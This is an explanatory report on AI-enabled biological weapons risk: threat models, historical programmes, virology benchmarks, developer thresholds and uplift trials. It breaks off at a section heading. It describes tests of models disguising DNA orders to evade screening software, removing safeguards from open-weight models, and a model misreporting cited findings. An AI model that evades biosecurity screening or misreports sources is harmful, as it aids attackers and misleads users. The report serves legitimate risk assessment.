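# Keeping frontier AI from being used to make biological weapons, and why it matters for public trust

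## The risk, and the two reasons for reducing it

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin released on purpose to harm people, animals or plants. Fakti's *The New Danger*, which explains the World Health Organization and United Nations definition, divides such a weapon into an agent and a system for spreading it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans these weapons, and 189 states have joined it. Very few governments have built working ones, and hardly any private groups have seriously tried. The concern is that artificial intelligence (AI) could change this. A system that answers questions the way an experienced biologist would can also answer them for a person who means harm, unless someone prevents it.

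Nobody knows precisely how much this adds to the danger. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, found that general-purpose systems can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. It also found that the effect on real-world risk is very uncertain because of the practical barriers to making a weapon, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. By contrast, an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), warned that improving models are lowering the expertise that misuse requires. In 2025, several developers released models with heavier safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse) because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help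 novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Models, tools and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research proposals on biosecurity, points applicants to a more exact definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under that definition, a frontier model must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model therefore loses the label as newer models overtake it, but it remains just as capable of whatever worried its testers.

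Biological design tools are narrower models that developers train on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of these models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. The same article notes that a fairly small model can do this if its training data are good enough, so it doesn't require the enormous computing budgets of the frontier companies. The two sorts of model can also be used together. One research topic in the AI Safety Fund's call is the possibility that a chat model might run a design tool for someone who could not run it unaided.

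Most of what these systems do for biology is useful, but it is hard to separate from what is dangerous because the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. This problem is called dual use. The AI Safety Fund observed that a model's ability to summarise research, design experiments and refine protocols could speed up drug development but also assist misuse. A user's request also does not reliably reveal its purpose. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found intent difficult to determine because sophisticated users can hide their motives.

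Uplift means how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The measured uplift depends on what those other resources are. A research team quoted in Hindustan Times compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published threshold for novices uses the tools that existed in 2021 as its baseline. Against that baseline, a new model can show large uplift even if it helps no more than last year's model did.

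Measuring uplift requires a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI could help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results of uplift tests, contains a worked example. The attackers in it are a small group with no more than an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject and about $15,000 in resources, trying to make an agent already subject to US government controls. Readers need this kind of description to judge whether a test result is relevant to the threat.

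A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Each threshold is based on a threat model. OpenAI's concerns novices and known threats, while one of Anthropic's concerns actors such as expert-backed teams and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Two companies can therefore both report that a model is "below the threshold" and mean quite different things.

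Safety and security are separate properties. In this context, a model is safe if it does not help a user do harm, and secure if nobody can steal it or remove its protections. A company could train a model to refuse every dangerous request, but a thief who copied its parameters (the learned numbers that make the model work) could retrain the copy to comply. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its security depends on how hard the protections are to remove. The AI Safety Fund asked for research on that problem and on deleting hazardous knowledge from a model altogether. It noted in 2024 that existing deletion methods typically failed when users tried adversarial prompts or trained the model further.

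### From intent to harm

An attack requires a series of successes. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), an analysis of one biological design tool, sets out seven steps, from forming the intention, through choosing, designing and testing an agent, to turning it into a weapon and releasing it. For each step, the paper rates the chance that the tool would make it easier as "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely". The paper states that these ratings are subjective judgements.

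*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts a similar idea into mathematical form. Its starting point is an attack tree, a diagram of the routes by which an attacker might succeed. In simplified notation, the expected harm is

$$E[H] = \sum_{\ell} \Pr(\ell)\, H_{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is one end point of the tree, $\Pr(\ell)$ is the probability of reaching it given everything that has to happen first, and $H_{\ell}$ is the harm that would follow.

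Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who already has the intention faces six further steps, with a 50 percent chance of completing each. If the steps are independent (a simplification), the chance of completing all six is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. Help that makes one step certain doubles it to about 3 percent. Help that raises the chance at every step to 70 percent increases the overall chance to about 12 percent, more than seven times the starting figure. If one step is nearly impossible, help with the other five hardly matters. An assessor therefore learns rather little from a high score on a test of a single step, and could easily miss modest help across the whole chain, even though such help could be serious.

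The odds at each step depend on who is attempting it. Analysts usually have three kinds of actor in mind:

- The lone novice has little or no laboratory training and not much money, and needs help almost everywhere along the chain.
- The trained group has real scientific skill but gaps in it, and limited facilities. Its size varies with the author. *STREAM (ChemBio)* pictures a handful of amateurs as its attackers, whereas *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes "moderately capable groups" of hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level ability.
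- The state programme has staff, laboratories, time and legal cover at home.

Defences that work against one of these actors may do nothing against another. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state can mostly get both, so other governments have to deter it instead. Safeguards on a commercial chatbot restrict access to information, so they are most useful against people who lack other sources of help.

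### What has held attackers back

Past programmes give some idea of which steps are hard. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, had intent in abundance. In the early 1990s it ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered, according to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Its repeated biological attacks appear to have harmed no human being at all. (The cult's nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, did kill people.)

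The cult lacked a particular kind of skill. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), the main study of the programme, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, who led the project, said at its launch that work with bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Practical skill that people learn by doing, and that written instructions do not fully convey, is usually called tacit knowledge. Bleek agrees that it mattered, but he also blames bungling. He thinks further obstacles would have stopped the cult even if it had overcome the early ones, though a more competent group might do better.

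The anthrax letters sent through the US mail in 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17 others, are close to the reverse case. In 2010 the Justice Department announced its finding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins died before prosecutors could file charges, so no court tested the finding. If it is right, one person already had, through his training and workplace, the capability that Aum could not buy. Many other scientists have had comparable skill and access and have never done anything of the kind, so among such people intent is much rarer than ability.

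The Soviet Union intended to build biological weapons and could recruit the scientists to do it. Its leaders began a large new programme around 1972, the year they signed the treaty that outlawed it, and placed much of the research in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a programme so secret that probably only a few members of the General Staff knew about the work when planning for the expansion began.

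Even state programmes were slow to turn expertise into weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, says in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that leading civilian virologists at one new Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons-specific skills, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. American veterans, whose programme had started from nothing, told her it took them about two decades. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, concludes that information and expertise do not guarantee success. Management, the organisation of work and the social setting can each stall a programme, and the need for secrecy makes all three worse because it stops people from learning from one another.

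She has since applied the same reasoning to AI. According to a summary of her views published by George Mason University (2024), new tools do not remove the barrier, because they require new expertise. She was judging much weaker models than today's. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the premise, arguing that analysts overrate tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures in full. The bomb is the weaker evidence, since Danzig argued that chemistry can be done from recipes more readily than biology can. The written procedures deserve more weight, because a model can learn craft knowledge once somebody has written it down.

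The historical cases are few and all predate capable AI, but they suggest where AI might change the risk. AI has no obvious effect on intent. It might supply some of the missing skill, if it can help a person work through failures as well as recite facts. Its effect on organisation gets less attention. One former Soviet scientist at first told Ouagrham-Gormley that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon, but changed his mind as he went through the stages, partly because no single person would have all the necessary expertise. A model with some competence in every specialism might reduce the number of people needed.

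### Preventing harm and earning trust

The obvious reason to keep frontier models from helping such people is to prevent deaths. Another is public trust: in its November 2024 call, the AI Safety Fund told applicants that ensuring safety is crucial to "avoid negative outcomes and build public trust". The fund was created in October 2023 and has received more than $10 million from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropies, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

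The sentence joins the two aims with "and", as if making the models safe would be enough to earn trust. The rest of the call is about the models. Its six lines of technical research include testing what models know and making their safeguards harder to remove, but none covers whether the public would learn of the results or believe them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects from this call and others, which share more than $5 million and all have technical titles.

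The argument about trust depends on three steps. First, accurate assessment of models and safeguards has to lead to credible information, which outsiders have good reason to believe. Second, that information has to lead to warranted trust, meaning that people rely on developers and regulators who are competent, honest and reliable in this matter, and not on those who aren't. Third, the information and trust together have to lead to rules that fit the risk, which means stopping dangerous help without taking away tools that vaccine researchers need.

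Any of these links could fail. The step from assessment to credible information is especially hard in biology, because the most convincing evidence of a dangerous capability often should not be published. The AI Safety Fund asked its grantees to share their work openly but allowed them to limit access where release would create a risk of harm. Outsiders then have to trust someone's account of the results, and they will want to know whose. The fund promised applicants that criticising its funders would not count against them. Since 2025, however, the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest developers set up, has managed the fund directly. This does not make the research wrong, but it gives sceptics a reason to question it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed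 for national security risks. Reviewing the models out of public view is not enough to meet that need.

Public trust in safeguards may not match how well they work. If safeguards work but people don't believe in them, lawmakers may restrict useful research for no gain in safety, and people may reject medicines or tools that would have helped them. The public may also trust safeguards that don't work, and Brent and McKelvey warn that flawed assessments may create this false sense of security. Misplaced trust is the more dangerous error because it removes the pressure to check the safeguards again.

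Experience is unlikely to correct either mistake quickly. When an aircraft design or a drug is unsafe, failures accumulate and people notice. But Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and spread weapons of this type, Aum's programme and the anthrax letters. Ten years without an attack would look much the same whether safeguards had stopped several attackers or nobody had tried.

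## Tests of what the models can do

Testers cannot ask people to build a weapon with a model's help, so they measure related abilities instead. They start from a threat model and choose a step that an attacker would have to complete. Then they write non-hazardous questions or computer tasks that draw on the same knowledge, and compare the model's score with that of human experts. A standard set of such questions or tasks is usually called a benchmark.

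In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues advise testers to test for capabilities, such as making an organism spread more easily, rather than work from a list of named pathogens. Lists go out of date quickly because modern biotechnology mixes parts of different organisms, and they can give a false sense of security. Pannu and colleagues would test first for anything that could start a pandemic, since harm from agents that do not spread is self-limiting. Nemesys Insights, which builds biosecurity assessments, organised its test of bacterial threats around the steps in an attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test had about 1,000 prompts, which its developers were withholding until reviewers had decided whether releasing them would be dangerous.

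### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) appears in developers' reports more often than any other test. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed it with support from the AI Safety Fund. The original version has 322 practical questions about how to fix virus research that has gone wrong, many of them based on photographs and microscope images. The results drew attention because troubleshooting is about as close as a written test can get to tacit knowledge. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio shares them with safety teams, regulators and academic researchers but does not post them publicly.

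In the recommended format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent.

That figure is low largely because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78 percent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only about 23 percent of the time ($0.78^6 \approx 0.23$). Someone who judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time would score about 53 percent. So a model can more than double the experts' score while being only moderately better at judging each statement.

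Current models more than double it. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56 percent, according to the system card (the safety document Anthropic publishes with a new model) from June 2026. Three earlier Claude models had scored 57, 50 and 47 percent. Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, scored 58 percent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September.

The differences among the top models' scores mean very little. Before the September tests, Anthropic updated the software that runs the VCT, and the update reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 went from 59 percent to 55, and Mythos 5 went from 56 to 59. Anthropic does not regard gaps of this size as meaningful.

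Downloadable (open-weight) models are at about the same level. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on four of SecureBio's question sets. Its VCT figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because they cover only the 107 text-only questions from a newer, 279-question version of the test.

| Test | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Best of the 13 |
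|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (general laboratory knowledge) | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology (interpreting research findings) | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens (laboratory methods and troubleshooting) | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

All 13 models beat the human reference on the human pathogens test, and the lowest score was 48.3 percent. Experts chose the pathogens for their potential use in weapons, so this test is nearer to the list-based approach that Pannu and colleagues advise against. The human references are also less exact than they look. For the molecular biology and pathogen tests, SecureBio gives a score above the median of experts who answered only questions in their own field, rather than the median itself.

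Small question sets also make the rankings unreliable. If the 107 virology questions are treated as a sample of troubleshooting questions in general, a score of 52 percent has a margin of error of more than nine points either way. Reflection AI places Beam third on that test, 1.6 points above two rivals. Chance may well explain the order of these models, though the gap between all of them and the experts is far too large for that.

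The work behind WMDP (2024), an older question set, combined measurement with "unlearning", the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists WMDP among the organisation's publications. Neither Anthropic nor Reflection AI included the question set in the 2026 biology results described here.

### From questions to tasks

Answering questions is a small part of doing biology, and testers have moved towards agentic tasks, in which a model runs code and uses software over many steps. SecureBio's set of such tasks is called ABC-Bench. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models can design pieces of DNA that fit together, get designs past screening software, and write code that operates a laboratory robot.

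Reflection AI ran two of these tasks using Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In the first task, the agent had to prepare ten DNA designs for ordering and assembly, and a program checked each design against four requirements. Three models passed every time. Beam passed 82 percent of its completed attempts, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten at least once. Passing the checks does not show that a supplier would accept the order or that the pieces would join in a laboratory.

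The second task tests whether an agent can disguise a sequence so that suppliers' order-checking software fails to recognise it. Scores were much lower on this task, with the best model averaging 46 percent and Beam 28 percent. When Reflection AI counted only Beam's best attempt out of three for each sequence, its score rose to 52 percent. An expert who can recognise a good design gets something like the higher figure by asking several times, but a novice who can't tell good attempts from bad ones can expect only the average.

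Anthropic has also used SecureBio's screening task but now plans to drop it. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic says the automatic grading can fail approaches that might work and pass designs that would not function biologically. This makes any score hard to interpret, whether high or low, so the low score should not reassure anyone.

In two longer tasks, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, the model has to plan a complex piece of virology from start to finish. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first task, slightly below two earlier models, and 0.91 on the second. Anthropic examined the answers and found that the first score was lower because Mythos 5 wrote more briefly and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. The company concluded that the model had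 not become less capable. Mythos 5.1 then scored 0.81 on the first task and 0.87 on the second. A decision based only on the 0.80 threshold would have depended partly on how wordy the model was.

Two of Anthropic's automated tests use harmless material. For the first, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences, each with a score. The model had to work out what made a sequence score well, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones. Dyno had set the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1's predictions beat the 90th percentile of those people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. In the second test, the model predicted which altered versions of a virus shell, of a kind that gene therapies use, would assemble properly. Using only its general knowledge, it did better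 than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model.

These two tests measure a model's ability to invent something new, whereas the VCT covers known methods. They fit the advice of Pannu and colleagues because they measure a capability without involving any dangerous organism. Anthropic calls each an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous version of the skill.

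### Ruling a danger out, and failing to

Developers use the logic of "necessary but insufficient" to turn test scores into decisions. Suppose a model could help make a weapon only if it could also pass a certain test. If the model fails, the developer can rule out the danger, provided the testers got the best performance out of it. If it passes, the developer cannot rule out the danger, though the model may still lack some other ability that the weapon requires.

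Bayes' rule shows how lopsided the evidence is. Write $D$ for "the model is dangerous" and $T$ for "it passes the test":

$$\frac{\Pr(D \mid T)}{\Pr(\text{not } D \mid T)} = \frac{\Pr(D)}{\Pr(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{\Pr(T \mid D)}{\Pr(T \mid \text{not } D)}$$

A dangerous model would almost certainly pass, so the top of the last fraction is close to 1, and the fraction's value depends mainly on how often harmless models pass. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by about ten if one in ten harmless models passes, but by only about 1.1 if nine in ten do, which makes it very weak evidence of danger.

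When developers have been unable to rule out a danger, they have mostly acted as if it were real. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early case. The company could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help its policy warned of, so it released the model under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It applied its "High" level for biology as a precaution, though it had not shown that the model would meaningfully help a novice.

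Anthropic's current scheme has two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type. CB-1 matches OpenAI's "High" more closely than CB-2 does.

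Tests now have almost no effect on whether Anthropic treats a new model as having CB-1 capabilities. It treats Mythos 5 as having them, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident either way, because that is its default unless it has compelling evidence to the contrary. It treats Mythos 5.1 the same way because the model is generally more capable than predecessors already treated as CB-1. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more recent model, as having CB-1 capabilities, and deployed it with the same protections against biological misuse as Opus 5. In 2025 the stricter protections followed from an assessment of a particular model, but by 2026 they had become the default, and a developer would need evidence to remove them.

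Reflection AI gave its model, Beam, a very different label despite similar scores. It rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which in its framework means the model makes no material difference relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on virology and came first on human pathogens, but rival models were close behind it or ahead. Reflection AI therefore judged that releasing Beam would add little risk. It also considered other evidence, including the model's refusals and a trial with 20 people.

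If a dozen equivalent models are already available to download, withholding one more prevents very little. But if each new model is compared only with the last few, the whole field could become far more dangerous without any single release counting as a material change. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem but obscures the change from one year's model to the next, so a regulator would want both comparisons.

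### The harder judgement about new weapons

The evidence on whether models cross the CB-2 threshold is still mixed. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 does not, but called the model "near the border" and said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially raise the team's chances of success.

Its strongest evidence for crossing the line came from an exercise in defending crops against an invented disease. Biologists worked in pairs with people skilled at using language models. Two of the three pairs whose biologist was a generalist outperformed all three pairs that included a plant disease specialist. If that result holds up, the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. In a similar exercise that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, with five pairs, the specialists did slightly better,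 though the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. With so few pairs, one unusually good participant could explain the difference between the two results.

Most of the evidence for the models' limits concerns their judgement. Expert reviewers found that Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything they considered new. It favoured elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on. Mythos 5.1 had many of the same faults. It improved in that it almost never invented a reference. But it occasionally misreported what the cited work had found, and only a reader who knew the field would notice.

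These findings depend on the opinions of a small number of experts. In the September tests, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few people in the world could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a 4 to any model Anthropic has tested. These ratings are probably more relevant to CB-2 than any automated score, since the experts could look at a whole plan. But they are much harder for others to repeat, and Anthropic ran most of the system card's evaluations itself.

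Anthropic put extra restrictions on advanced biology in the generally available versions of both models, even though it had judged that neither reached the CB-2 threshold. This seems the right way to handle a borderline finding. A company using a yes-or-no threshold has to describe an uncertain judgement as a settled one, and the safeguards affect what a user can do more than the label does.

### From a score to a risk

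*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, posted the review as a preprint, and it had not been peer reviewed when he announced it. He used to work at Signature Science, one of the firms behind Anthropic's long virology tasks.

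The distance has several causes, and they do not all distort the picture in the same direction.

Saturation makes a test uninformative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, examined the problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its common form, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ gets a question right is

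$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong from weak. The information a question provides is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is greatest when a model has an even chance. A question that a model gets right 95 percent of the time provides about a fifth as much. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks have stopped being informative in this way. They also found a set of difficult tasks that still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in these, and in theory they are the ones most relevant to real-world risk. That finding should worry anyone who assumed that models had merely been polishing their scores on easy questions.

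Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. If the answers were in its training data, the test measures memory. Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, so its training data might include anything published before then. SecureBio's restrictions on who can obtain the VCT reduce this risk, and Dyno's use of unpublished sequences comes close to eliminating it.

Weak prompting and technical faults usually do the reverse. Some of the models that Reflection AI tested printed a stray symbol with their answers, and the scoring program would have treated those answers as missing if the testers had not corrected for it. Anthropic discovered only later that tool errors had affected its tests of Opus 4.8, though the effect on the scores was very small. On three of the four question sets in Reflection AI's report, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a cautious model can look like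 an ignorant one. (Anthropic tries to avoid this by testing a version with the safeguards removed, but even that version occasionally held back.)

A model's score also depends on how much time and computing it gets. In one version of the RNA challenge, Anthropic gave the models a longer time limit, twice the text allowance, and eight earlier attempts with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Anyone using a low score to rule out a danger therefore has to show that a patient user couldn't have got more out of the model, which no test can fully establish.

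Secrecy is harder to fix because limiting access to the questions protects against both contamination and misuse. But it also prevents most readers from checking whether the questions were good or the marking was fair. Reporting standards such as STREAM (ChemBio) are one attempt to address this.

The biggest gap in these tests is practical work, since no result in this section required anyone to make an organism. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test experimentally whether its model's biological designs would work. Its reviewers also noticed that users of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while users who did not carried them forward. A model that answers 58 percent of troubleshooting questions completely correctly gets something wrong in the other 42 percent, and a beginner can't easily tell which answers those are. This is a good reason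 to think that high scores overstate the help a novice would get, but a much weaker reason to think so for trained groups.

One argument for these tests is that they are fast. Reflection AI ran each of its automated benchmarks three times on 13 models, and any developer can repeat the tests whenever a new model is ready. Trials with people are slower and cost far more. SecureBio argues that good measurements let developers put protections in place as soon as a model's capabilities reach a certain level. The tests of 2025 were useful as warnings, even though they could not estimate how much harm a model might cause.

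The reply is convincing for a first warning but less so for later ones. Every recent model, closed or open, has scored high enough on the VCT to raise concern, so another score in the fifties gives a developer no new reason to act. The tests that can still give early warning are the hard tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified and design tests like Dyno's, where scores are still changing. Even for these, Anthropic now describes automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging models of this class. To find out whether a model helps a beginner get further in a real laboratory, testers have to watch beginners try.

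## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Uplift trials are designed like medical trials. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another only the internet, set both the same tasks, and compare the results.

A trial's design has to rule out other reasons why one group might do better. If participants could choose their group, the most determined might all choose the model, and the results would partly reflect their determination. Random assignment prevents this by spreading determination, talent and experience across the groups. The control group gets the internet because any attacker already has it. Without it, researchers would credit the model with everything a search engine can do.

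Scorers should be blinded, meaning they don't know which group produced the work, because someone who expects AI to help may score the AI group's work generously. Participants can't be blinded, since they know whether they have a chatbot. Researchers should also pre-register the trial by stating publicly, before they start, which outcome will settle the question. This stops them from picking a flattering result afterwards. If a model makes no difference and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" finding.

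### Plans on paper

The best-known early trials tested planning rather than laboratory work. In a RAND study published in early 2024, teams playing attackers drafted plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The graders' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. At about the same time, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's participants used public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals, while OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less. Both trials used much weaker models than today's, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

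A year later the results looked different. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI group used a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans against a detailed rubric and counted the critical failures. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group's and had substantially fewer critical failures. This was one reason Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to that model.

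Anthropic has continued to run written trials, including two for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, a third-party digest of the system card, reports that people using Mythos Preview in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophic scenario trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The digest also reports 5.6 failures for Opus 4.5, fewer than for the newer Opus 4.6, so differences of about one failure may reflect who took part as much as which model they used.

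Nobody carries out the plans, so a plan's grade depends on whether it convinces an expert reader. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence.

The laboratory trials published before 2026 were so small that they could detect only a very large effect. Anthropic ran one in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran another with ten of its employees, who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and did not find a significant difference.

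### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The non-profit Active Site ran it, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders, which advised on the design but had no authority over it. The forum and one other funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

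The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields.

Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and did not connect to one another. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items.

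An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the assignment. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including new ones released during the trial, and the models ran without safety classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests). Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group assignments. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples before passing them to the scorers.

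The pre-registered primary outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The table gives the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often. The 95 percent interval is roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data.

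| Outcome in the Active Site trial | Ratio of success rates, AI to internet | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

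Every interval includes 1, the value that indicates no effect. Cell growing came closest to a clear result. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was statistically significant, at 79.7 percent to 62.5 percent. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and because it was one of several that Hong and colleagues made without adjusting for the number of tests.

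Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86 percent. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome.

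AI appears more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached that step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead carries over. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task estimated the probability that AI helped at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

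### How large an effect the trial could miss

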